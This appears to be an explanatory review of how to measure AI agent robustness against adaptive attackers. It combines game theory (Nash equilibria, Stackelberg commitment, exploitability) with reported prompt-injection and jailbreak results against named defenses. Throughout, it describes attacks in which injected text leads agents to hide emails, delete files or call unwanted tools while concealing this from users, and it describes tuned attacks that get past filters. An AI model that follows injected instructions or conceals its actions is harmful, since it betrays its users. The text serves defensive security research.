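# Evaluating AI Agent Robustness When Attackers Adapt

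## Attackers, defenders and the order in which they move

An AI agent is a program that uses a trained model, usually a large language model, to take actions as well as produce text. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the usual construction. The software prompts a model, processes the output (which may call for a web search or running code), and includes the result in the next prompt. An agent is robust to the extent that it keeps doing what its user wants while somebody else tries to make it do something different.

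Robustness is hard to measure because attackers can react to defenses, whereas a set of arithmetic problems stays the same however good a model becomes at solving them. An attacker whose first method is blocked looks for another, and the agent's developer may then block that one too. Researchers have used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcomes depend on what other people decide, to say what a robustness score means under these conditions.

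### How attackers reach an agent

Many attacks arrive as text. For example, a stranger can put instructions in an email, hoping that the agent reading it will follow them. This is called indirect prompt injection. When it makes an agent take harmful actions, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls it agent hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) explains that the attack works because the developer's trusted instructions and the untrusted outside data generally reach the model as one combined input. In an example from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. One message looks like marketing but contains hidden instructions. The agent marks an email about a critical deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary, and the user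 sees nothing wrong.

An attacker can also act as another player in the agent's environment, without planting any text. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained opponents for simulated humanoid robots that had learned by playing against themselves. The opponents reliably won, even though their movements looked random and uncoordinated. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained opponents against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any human. These opponents won more than 97% of games without playing Go well.

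Computer networks combine the two routes. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) simulates a network whose machines host language-model agents. The attacker injects instructions into what one agent reads, and that agent can pass them on to its neighbours. The defender inspects, resets or isolates machines based on unreliable signals.

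The defender is the agent together with its safeguards, such as filters on what it reads or limits on the tools it may use.

### Threat models and attack success rates

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, can do and knows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) puts threat models in a form suited to measurement, with a criterion for success, a distribution over attackers' goals, and the conditions attackers work under, including their resources and information.

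Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 leading models across 41 scenarios. Its threat model was unusually explicit. The attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, such as an email, a file or a web page. The attacker sees the whole conversation up to that point, including which tools the agent has used but not their full definitions, and knows the exact action to provoke. The agent then takes one turn. In most scenarios, the attack succeeds only if the agent performs the harmful action and gives no sign of it in its final reply.

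Real attackers seldom see this much, so Dziemian and colleagues present their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. Their threat model excludes attackers who can continue the conversation and adjust to the agent's replies, so the bound does not cover them.

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches its goal. In the competition it ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since superseded. CAISI, whose staff worked on the analysis, reports in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that attackers succeeded at least once against every model.

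Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants made 271,588 tries, submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of tries or 12.8% of submissions.

An evaluator can also count a series of tries as one attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, since 1 − 0.99^392 ≈ 0.98. This assumes that the tries are independent and that the chance stays the same. CAISI staff saw a smaller rise when they attacked an agent running on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Averaged over five malicious tasks, the success rate rose from 57% on one try to 80% over 25. If every task had a 57% chance on each independent try, at least one of the 25 tries would almost certainly have succeeded, so the chance must have been much lower for some tasks.

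A person or program also has to decide whether an attack worked. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which attacks truly succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, a spurious gap of 14 points.

### Two defenses and two attacks

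Suppose a developer has two sets of safeguards for the same agent, D1 and D2, and attackers have two methods, A1 and A2. Set aside all the trouble with counting and judging, and suppose the true attack success rates are these:

| | Attack A1 | Attack A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense D1 | 10% | 60% |
| Defense D2 | 50% | 20% |

This is a payoff matrix, a table that gives the numerical result of each defender strategy against each attacker strategy. The attacker wants a high result and the defender wants a low one.

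A tester who wants one score per defense has to decide how much of each attack to include. If 80% of the test attacks are A1, attackers beat D1 20% of the time and D2 44% of the time, so D1 looks much better. If 80% are A2, attackers beat D1 50% of the time and D2 26% of the time, so D2 looks much better. The ranking flips when A1 makes up half of the attacks, at which point attackers beat either defense 35% of the time. Each score is correct for an attacker who keeps using the two attacks in the tested proportions, whatever the developer deploys. An adaptive attacker does not keep to fixed proportions, because it chooses its attack in response to the defender it faces.

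*Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) formally defines the terms needed to deal with that attacker. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the opponent. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, and the defender's best response to A2 is D2. The attacker's best response to D2 is A1, and the defender's best response to A1 is D1, so two sides that keep answering each other's last move will repeat the same sequence of strategies.

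The way out is to randomize. A mixed strategy is a choice among strategies made at random with stated probabilities. Say the defender uses D1 with probability *p* and D2 otherwise. Then, in percentage points:

- A1 succeeds at a rate of 10*p* + 50(1 − *p*) = 50 − 40*p*.
- A2 succeeds at a rate of 60*p* + 20(1 − *p*) = 20 + 40*p*.

Using D1 more often helps against A1 but hurts against A2, so the worse of the two rates is lowest where they are equal. This happens at *p* = 3/8, where both are 35%. If the attacker uses A1 with probability *q*, the rates are 60 − 50*q* against D1 and 20 + 30*q* against D2. These are equal at *q* = 1/2, where both are again 35%.

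The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The 35% is the value of the game. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) explains why sophisticated players who meet repeatedly should average this value. An attacker getting less than 35% could switch to the half-and-half mixture, which guarantees at least that much, and a defender conceding more than 35% could switch to the 3/8 mixture, which concedes at most that much.

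The equilibrium mixture concedes 35% against everything in the table, including an attacker who really does use A1 80% of the time. D1 alone would concede only 20% against that attacker, so a defender who knew for certain which attacks were coming would do better without the guarantee.

### Who sees what before choosing

The 35% applies when each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If the attacker goes first, it must commit to a single attack, and the defender can pick the best defense against it. The defender would use D1 against A1, which would then succeed 10% of the time, and D2 against A2, which would succeed 20% of the time. The attacker can therefore achieve at most 20%. A fixed benchmark puts attackers in this weak position because its attacks stay the same while developers tune their defenses.

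With the same attacks and defenses, the defender does worse if the order is reversed and the defender moves first. If the developer deploys a single defense and the attacker can see which one, A2 succeeds 60% of the time against D1, and A1 succeeds 50% of the time against D2. A careful developer therefore deploys D2, which limits the attacker to 50%.

| What the players know when they choose | Attack success rate |
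|---|---|
| The attacker fixes one attack; the defender sees it and answers | 20% |
| Both choose unseen and may randomize | 35% |
| The defender fixes its probabilities; the attacker sees them, but not which defense the draw produces | 35% |
| The defender deploys one defense; the attacker sees it and answers | 50% |

The third and fourth rows are easy to confuse. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from picking at random and letting the opponent see the result. If the defender draws D1 with probability 3/8 but the attacker always learns the result, the attacker's average success rate is 3/8 × 60% + 5/8 × 50%, or 53.75%, which is worse for the defender than always deploying D2.

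Researchers who model physical security usually assume the setup in the third row. In *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), for example, the attacker knows the defender's probabilities but has to plan before the defender draws the day's deployment. Whether an AI agent has the same protection depends on how its developer uses randomness. If the agent draws a new safeguard for every request, an attacker may learn over time how often each one is used, but still has to write each attack without knowing which safeguard it will meet. If the developer draws a defense once and ships it, an attacker with enough queries may work out which defense it is facing, which moves the game to the fourth row.

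When the attacker can see the defense, the best one to choose may be one the defender would want to change after the attacker responds. D2 is the best single defense to show an attacker, who answers with A1, but against A1 the defender would prefer D1. *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks* (2026) contains a similar case with sensor placements, which shows that the outcome of a visible commitment to one fixed strategy need not be a Nash equilibrium.

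John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of moves does not matter in a two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, provided both players can randomize and keep their draws hidden. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. If both players choose their probabilities as well as they can, the attack success rate is the same whether the defender or the attacker announces its probabilities first. This rate is called the value of the game. In the example, the success rate without randomization is 20% with one order and 50% with the other, while with randomization it is 35% in either order.

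The value applies only to the listed strategies. If someone invents a third attack that beats each defense 70% of the time, the value of the enlarged game is 70%, and no mixture of D1 and D2 can lower it.

### When the attacker's gain is not the defender's loss

Measuring attacks by success rate produces a zero-sum game almost by construction. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the two sides' shares always add up to 100%, and Conitzer notes that a constant total is equivalent to a total of zero. In real attacks, the defender's losses need not equal the attacker's gains. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) lists legal fees, data recovery costs, lost reputation and downtime among the victim's losses, and the attacker gains none of these. Vassilev and colleagues observe that a system tuned for robustness may become less accurate, and that loss doesn't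 benefit the attacker either. In the simulated agent network of Lanier and colleagues, the attacker gains the value of the goals it plants, the defender loses the value of the work that gets corrupted, and the two amounts are independent.

*Comparing Decision Support Approaches for Cyber Security Investment* (2015) includes a proof that the equilibrium stays the same when one side's payoffs are a negative rescaling of the other's. If the defender loses four times what the attacker gains in every successful attack, the 3/8 and the 1/2 still hold. That guarantee no longer holds when the ratio varies from attack to attack, as it plainly does for agents. The five malicious tasks in CAISI's tests ranged from sending an innocuous email to copying and deleting a user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

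Suppose, in the same example, that every success is worth 1 to the attacker, but the defender loses 1 when A1 succeeds and 4 when A2 succeeds. If neither side sees the other's choice before moving, the defender still plays D1 3/8 of the time, because that leaves the attacker with no preference between its methods. The attacker now uses A1 80% of the time, and the defender loses an average of 0.56 per attempt. Now suppose the defender can publicly commit to its probabilities and sets D1 slightly below 3/8. The attacker then slightly prefers A1, which harms the defender less, and the average loss falls to about 0.35. The attack success rate is about 35% in both cases, so a tester who recorded only that rate would miss a drop of more than a third in the harm done.

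When a game is not zero-sum, the order of moves can matter even if players randomize. Game theorists call a game a Stackelberg game when one player publicly commits to a strategy before the other moves. Conitzer explains that, under mild assumptions about how the opponent breaks ties, committing to a well-chosen mixed strategy never leaves a player worse off than a Nash equilibrium would, and sometimes leaves it better off.

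In the example, the defender's probabilities hardly changed, but the attacker's response did. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014), proved something similar for a family of games in which a defender assigns guards to targets. If guards who can cover a set of targets can also cover any part of it, every optimal commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender can use the same plan whether or not the attacker is watching. According to *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, the existing equivalence results do not directly cover attackers who coordinate strikes on several targets.

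## Why low attack success on a fixed test set does not show robustness

Developers of a new defense usually test it on a public benchmark, a fixed collection of tasks and attacks that anyone can run. A popular one, AgentDojo, simulates assistants for banking, travel, office work and the messaging service Slack, and plants malicious instructions in the data they read. If almost none of the attacks succeed, the developers report that their defense works. The argument against this inference has three premises:

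1. A claim that an agent is robust is a claim about the attackers it will meet.
2. Those attackers can observe how the agent behaves and change their attacks accordingly.
3. A fixed test set contains attacks that people wrote for other targets.

If all three are true, a low success rate on the fixed set does not support the claim. In the earlier example with two defenses, a test set containing only A1 would make D1 look strong, although A2 beats it 60% of the time. A defense with a good score may still be strong, but we cannot distinguish it from a weak one by that score alone.

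### How well the premises hold

A developer can avoid the first premise by claiming only that an agent resists the attacks in AgentDojo, though people who call an agent robust usually mean more than that. The narrower claim may be true, and if most attackers copy old attacks from the internet, it is useful to know. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues at length against fixed test sets, but it also says that imperfect detectors are worth having because they stop some unsophisticated attackers.

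The second premise is partly an assumption. Nasr and colleagues assume, as is conventional in computer security, that the attacker knows how the system works. They do not measure how often real criminals tune an attack to a particular agent.

Tuning an attack can make it succeed much more often. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) had groups of AI agents search for injections that would make a model call a tool unrelated to the user's request. In one comparison, Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with up to 150 queries per scenario. The attacking agents succeeded in 65% of scenarios when they kept no record of what had worked in earlier ones, and in 95% when they kept one. With a weaker attacker, Gemini 3.8 Flash itself, the success rate rose from 9% to 39%. The weaker attacker also did better when it could see the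 defender's reasoning. Using a list of approaches prepared in advance, it succeeded in 27% of scenarios when the reasoning was hidden and 39% when it was visible.

The third premise matters only if attacks work less well on a new target, which is often the case. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) took injections that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on other models. The injections succeeded 22% to 36% of the time against larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time against GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

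Hofer and colleagues also tuned injections to GPT-5 directly. The average success rate was still only about 5%, but over four runs they found at least one working attack for 30% of the task pairs (a user's request combined with an attacker's goal). They used a different search method for this experiment, so the tuning may not explain the whole difference.

Attacks also become less effective against newer models. Kurakin and colleagues report that attacks from the public competition described earlier now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their own strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 34% of scenarios when it could make 320 queries. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because Kurakin and colleagues wrote new scenarios with mostly harmless goals and switched off the safeguards that Google runs outside the model.

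Low scores on fixed sets are even less informative for two other reasons. Nasr and colleagues point out that many developers use known attacks to build a defense and then rely on it to generalize, which risks overfitting. A low score may also have nothing to do with the defense. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran AgentDojo's standard attack on an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5 and had no added defense. The attack succeeded 0.3% of the time, so even a useless defense would have appeared to stop nearly every attack on that agent.

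### Twelve defenses tested again

Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their developers' own tests. Some target prompt injection, and others target jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker and tries to make a model break its developer's rules.

For each defense, the researchers picked the kind of attack they thought most likely to work and tuned it. They used three automated methods:

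- Gradient descent uses the model's internal calculations to improve an attack step by step.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by trial and error.
- Evolutionary search has a language model keep rewriting the most promising attempts.

The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, to make sure they were not just exploiting flaws in the scoring.

| Approach | Defense | Result of tuned attacks |
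|---|---|---|
| Changing the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% success |
| Changing the prompt | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| Changing the prompt | RPO | 96% to 98% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | 100% |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Adding a detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | above 90% |
| Adding a detector | PIGuard | 71% |
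| Relying on a secret | Data Sentinel | evaded in every case |
| Relying on a secret | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

The clearest comparison between fixed and tuned attacks comes from tests of two defenses on the AgentDojo benchmark. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's own attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defenses, while tuned attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Since the benchmark and the defenses were the same in both tests, the difference came from the attacks.

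The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. On a selected subset of scenarios and defenses, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the participants collectively succeeded 100% of the time. The 100% means that at least one participant beat each scenario. It does not measure how likely a typical attacker is to succeed.

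### The precedent of image classifiers

Researchers had already seen this problem with programs that label images. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the program mislabels it. Ma and colleagues recount that many defenses against adversarial examples did well on fixed attacks until Athalye, Carlini and Wagner adapted the attacks to them in 2018. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues broke 13 defenses whose developers had already run adaptive attacks of their own. This second result is more troubling because it shows that a badly done adaptive test is not enough.

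One approach that did survive, according to Nasr and colleagues, was generating fresh attacks against an image classifier throughout its training. This made classifiers meaningfully more robust, but only against the kinds of attack used in training. Training on a fixed stock of attacks did not have this effect.

Image classifiers were also easier to test because algorithms that needed little compute broke their defenses more effectively than any person could. A researcher could run a strong test with a program alone. Nasr and colleagues found in 2025 that automated attacks on language models were slower and less reliable, and that skilled people still outperformed them. People's advantage may be shrinking. By late 2026, Kurakin and colleagues were using AI agents to find attacks on models that resisted nearly all the attacks people had written for the earlier competition.

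### Retests with weaker attackers

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a lot of help. Against the detectors, for example, the attacker could see the detector's confidence that each attempt was malicious. Ma and colleagues tried an attacker with much less access. It did not know which defense the agent used or what the user would ask. It learned only how often an injection succeeded, and it had six rounds to improve.

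Even so, success rates rose against most of the defenses that had done well on the fixed attack. With an agent running on GPT-4o-mini:

| Defense | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% |

These increases are far smaller than the ones Nasr and colleagues found, and they depend on the model. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate against PIGuard rose from 0% to only 4.6%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a similar pattern, comparing the best fixed attack on each defense with the best adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones, a gap of about 20 points. The gap on Llama-3.1-8B was 11.5 points.

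Ma and colleagues also found that their attacks beat PIGuard 17% of the time when the user spelled out exactly what to do, and 54% of the time when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said. A benchmark in which most users give precise instructions will therefore understate the risk to people who delegate more.

### What PromptArmor's survival shows

Some developers test their defenses against an attacker that adapts. PromptArmor uses a general-purpose language model to find and delete injected instructions before the agent reads its data. In *PromptArmor*, Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested it on AgentDojo's 629 combinations of a user task and an attacker's goal. With GPT-4.1 as the filter, no attacks succeeded, compared with 55% against an agent with no defense. If those 629 cases were a random sample of the attacks PromptArmor would face, we could be 95% confident that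 the true success rate was below 0.5%.

Shi and colleagues then used AgentVigil, a program that generates attacks and refines the ones that work, against agents with PromptArmor installed. The five best attack templates it found succeeded 0.34% of the time.

The strength of this evidence depends on how good the attacks were. Against agents with no defense, the same five templates succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 70% for templates that AgentVigil had developed on undefended agents. The success rates fit two explanations. Attacks may have to become much less effective to get past PromptArmor, which would count in the defense's favor. Or AgentVigil may have learned very little because nearly every attempt failed, leaving it few successes to build on.

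The second explanation is plausible. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train attackers against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model trained to resist injections. An attacker trained with a standard method succeeded 5% of the time, no better than fixed attacks (4% to 7%), because too few of its early attempts had worked for it to learn from them. They then changed the method so that the attacker kept exploring and learned more from each rare success. The new attacker succeeded 87% of the time. Both attackers started from the same model and trained on the same 100 examples. A tester who had tried only the standard method would have wrongly concluded that the defense withstood adaptive attack.

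PromptArmor itself did much worse in other hands. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, attacked it in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, moving to the next stage only when the previous one failed:

| Stage | Added success against PromptArmor | Added success against Sanitizer |
|---|---|---|
| Existing benchmark attack | 8.0 points | 0.0 points |
| Seven new templates | 64.0 points | 12.5 points |
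| Adaptive attacker that knows the defense, ten rounds | 3.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Total | 75.5% | 30.0% |

Most of PromptArmor's failures came from the seven templates, which are also a fixed set. Bhagwatkar and colleagues designed the staged attack partly to show that attackers could get past defenses like PromptArmor, so they had already adapted it to this kind of defense before testing. An attacker who has thought about the defense may not need any feedback from it.

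Part of the gap may instead arise because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results. Their 8% in the first stage is well above what Shi and colleagues reported. The other defense in the table, Sanitizer, is Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own and rewrites incoming data to leave out suspicious instructions. It had a perfect score on AgentDojo's existing attacks, but their stronger attacks succeeded against it 30% of the time.

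An attack's success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attack against the same defense could achieve, so a low rate does not rule out a stronger attack. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests of Gemini 4 Argon, for example, three weaker Gemini models almost never succeeded in attacking it within 150 queries, but a copy of Argon did in 13% of scenarios.

The same caution applies when developers use an automated attacker to strengthen a model. OpenAI trained an attacker called GPT-Red and used it to harden GPT-5.6, which *GPT-Red* (2026) describes as highly robust to prompt injection. GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that unfold over several turns or involve media other than text, so it is a weaker test of the model's robustness to those attacks.

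### Defenses that have held so far

Several defenses have held up under adaptive testing, and they tend not to rely on a model recognizing an attack. Progent checks each tool call against rules about what the agent may do. CaMeL tracks where each piece of data comes from, so that untrusted text cannot trigger a sensitive action. Even if an attacker fools the model, these defenses can still block an action such as a money transfer.

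In tests by Ma and colleagues, adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time against Progent on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 52.4% with no defense. CaMeL was the most effective defense overall. ROPE, which some of the same researchers developed, also held up well.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, ran a separate test of Progent on a small open model. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. A handwritten adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Because it did worse than the standard attacks, it was a weak test of Progent's robustness, and Narisetty and colleagues say that a single template on a weak model does not settle the question.

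*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that tried to extract secrets from models and revised its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter in ordinary program code, which checked each response before the user saw it, let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a filter is probably easier to write for leaked secrets than for, say, payments the user did not want.

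Robustness of this kind usually makes the agent less useful. CaMeL reduced the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks more than any other defense on four of the five models that Ma and colleagues tested. Progent reduced that rate by at most seven percentage points, while the detectors PIGuard and Protect AI cut it by a quarter to a half. Yin and colleagues tested seven defenses that filter the input or change the prompt, including PromptArmor, and found none that both resisted their trained attacker and left the model as useful as before. An agent that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of how much useful work the agent still does.

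### Objections

One good adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim of robustness, but this sort of testing does not show which defense is best. Nasr and colleagues warn that their attack success rates are not comparable across defenses, because they mostly kept each defense's original evaluation and varied the attack. The rate was 71% for PIGuard and 96% for MetaSecAlign, but this does not show that PIGuard is better, since a different attack might have reversed the order.

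This is a fair complaint from anyone who has to choose a defense. Ma and colleagues partly answer it by testing all ten defenses against the same kind of attacker with the same budget. The ranking still depends on the attacker. Their method beat four earlier adaptive attacks against most defenses, but was not the strongest against DRIFT and only tied for strongest against ROPE.

Real attackers have limited resources, but Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power because they want to know whether a defense works, not how much computing power it takes to break. They compare this with cryptography, where a code counts as secure only if breaking it would take more computation than current technology can deliver. By that standard, a defense is not secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day.

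That standard seems too strict for many agents. A thief may not use a day of computing to get into one person's calendar, and a defense that makes attacks unprofitable is good enough. But this objection does little to justify the defenses that failed. The attacker that raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0% to 28% had six rounds and almost no information, and the one that beat Meta-SecAlign-8B was a small open model. An attacker who finds an injection that works on a popular agent can also use it on many people, which makes the attack worth more. The objection is stronger for a model like Gemini 4 Argon, which only a very capable attacker could beat. A developer could reasonably claim that such a model resists weaker attackers within a stated number of queries.

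Fixed test sets still have uses that adaptive tests cannot easily replace. A developer can rerun the same attacks after every update, and a sudden rise in the success rate is a clear sign that something has broken. A high success rate also shows that an agent is not robust, even to old attacks. Other researchers can repeat the test, which is harder with adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues complain that Nasr and colleagues' attacks are hard to reproduce because they often needed human involvement. Kurakin and colleagues found only one earlier adaptive attacker that they could rerun, because most researchers do not release their attacking models for fear of misuse. That attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in just 2 of 80 scenarios.

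A reproducible benchmark can still be inaccurate. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that Agent Security Bench, another popular test, forces the attacker's tools into the agent's toolset and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When they let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9%. Fixed tests can therefore understate an agent's robustness as well as overstate it.

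Some researchers now combine the two approaches. Ma and colleagues have released a library of attacks that they had already tuned to particular models and defenses, so that others can run them easily. The library is a much harder test of those defenses than the attacks that came with AgentDojo, but its attacks will not have been written for defenses built later.

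## Exploitability

A test score depends on who chose the attacks. To remove that dependence, game theorists measure a strategy against the opponent that does best against it. The exploitability of a defender is the success rate of the best possible attack on it, minus the value of the game. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) gives the general definition for two-player zero-sum games: it is what a best-responding opponent wins above its own game value. For attack success rates, the formula is:

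exploitability of *d* = (maximum over all attacks *a* of *S*(*d*, *a*)) − *v*

Here *S*(*d*, *a*) is the success rate of attack *a* against defender strategy *d*, and *v* is the value. In the earlier example with two defenses and two attacks, the value was 35%.

| Defender strategy | A1 succeeds | A2 succeeds | Best attack | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10% | 60% | 60% | 25 points |
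| D2 | 50% | 20% | 50% | 15 points |
| D1 with probability 3/8, otherwise D2 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 0 points |

The calculation only needs to consider A1 and A2 individually, because the success rate of any mixture of them is a weighted average of their two rates and can't exceed the higher one.

The value is the same for every defender, so a tester who only wants to rank defenses can leave it out and compare worst-case success rates. Subtracting the value shows how much a better choice among the available defenses could have helped. It doesn't show whether the agent is safe, which its users would care about more. If someone invents the attack that beats each defense 70% of the time, the value rises to 70%, and all three strategies in the table have an exploitability of zero.

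### Scoring both sides

Attackers can be exploitable too. An attacker who always uses A1 succeeds only 10% of the time against D1, which is 25 points below the value. The sum of both players' exploitability is called NashConv, and it is zero only at a Nash equilibrium. For D1 and A1 it is (60 − 35) + (35 − 10) = 50 points. Because the value cancels out, researchers can compute the sum without solving the game first, as *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) points out.

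In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) write the same quantity as the sum of the two players' regrets. A player's regret is how much it could gain by switching to its best response while the other player keeps the same strategy. When the defender plays D1 and the attacker plays A1, the attacker would gain 50 points by switching to A2 and the defender would gain nothing by switching, so the sum is again 50.

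Readers have to check which definition of exploitability a paper uses. Nie and colleagues use the sum itself. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) halve it in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, which would give 25 points for the same pair.

In a general-sum game, where one side's gain need not equal the other's loss, there is no single value to subtract. Lanier and colleagues therefore define the exploitability of a pair of strategies as the larger of the two players' regrets. A score of zero still means that neither player gains by changing alone, but it no longer limits how much the defender can lose to other attackers. In the earlier case, the defender loses 1 when A1 succeeds and 4 when A2 succeeds. At equilibrium neither side has any regret, and the defender loses 0.56 per attempt on average. An attacker who switched entirely to A2 would do no worse,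 still succeeding 35% of the time, but the defender's average loss would rise to 1.40.

### Searching for the best attack

Calculating exact exploitability requires finding an exact best response, which computers can do only in fairly small games. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that find one in roughly 30 to 90 seconds for five games, including versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. The largest of these games has about 27 million information states (situations as a player sees them). Timbers and colleagues describe the calculation as barely feasible for a form of poker with about 10^14 decision points, while no-limit Texas hold'em has around 10^160.

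Text injections are even harder to test exhaustively. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^500 possible injections just 100 tokens long. A tester generally has to run the agent to find out what any one of them does.

Testers therefore train an attacker against a fixed defender. This makes finding a good attack a single-player learning problem, so standard reinforcement learning applies. Any attack they find gives only a lower bound on the worst case, so a failed search is weak evidence that the defender is robust.

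Suppose a search against D1 finds only A1, which has a success rate of 10%. The estimated exploitability is then 10 − 35 = −25 points, but true exploitability can't be negative. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) reports negative estimates for this reason in a resource-allocation game. A tester can tell from a negative estimate that the search failed, but an estimate of 5 points for D1 would also be wrong and would look plausible.

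*Virtual Double Oracle* (2026) expresses the exploitability of a pair of strategies in the full game as the sum of two terms. The first, which is all that a test measures, is their exploitability against the strategies found so far. The second is whatever the players could gain from responses that nobody has found.

Timbers and colleagues tested their attacker on games small enough to solve exactly. The attacker combined a neural network with a search through possible moves, and could consult the defender's strategy. Against defenders trained with a standard learning method, it achieved 93% of the true NashConv in a small poker game and 97% in Liar's Dice.

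Chess was harder for the attacker, which learned to beat a chess program early in that program's training, after 50,000 batches of data, but not after 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker had nothing to learn from because it never happened to win, much as the first attacker trained against Meta-SecAlign-8B had too few successes to learn from. Better attackers almost certainly existed, since the chess program could not beat the ordinary chess engine Stockfish above level 5.

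Testers can improve a lower bound on exploitability by trying several kinds of attacker and reporting the most successful. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026), for example, trained three attackers by different methods. This helps if the methods fail in different ways, but the result is still a lower bound.

### Strong poker programs with large weaknesses

The best evidence that a strong player can be highly exploitable comes from poker. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, studied programs for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. In that year's Annual Computer Poker Competition, fewer than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand separated the top three programs in their matches with each other. (The big blind is a forced bet that serves as a unit of money.)

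Lisý and Bowling built a simple attacker called local best response. It queries a poker program for how it would play each possible hand, and uses the results to work out which cards the program probably holds. It then picks the action with the highest expected winnings, looking only one action ahead and assuming that nobody bets again.

Slumbot and Act1, the poker programs that placed second and third, were tested along with two older competitors. With 97.5% confidence, each was exploitable for more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, while a player who folds every hand loses only 0.75. The winner was not tested because its developers could not take part before the deadline.

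Slumbot had beaten Act1 in the competition, but local best response won more from Slumbot (4,020) than from Act1 (3,302). This suggests that the better competitor was more exploitable, but both figures are lower bounds, and a better attacker might reverse their order.

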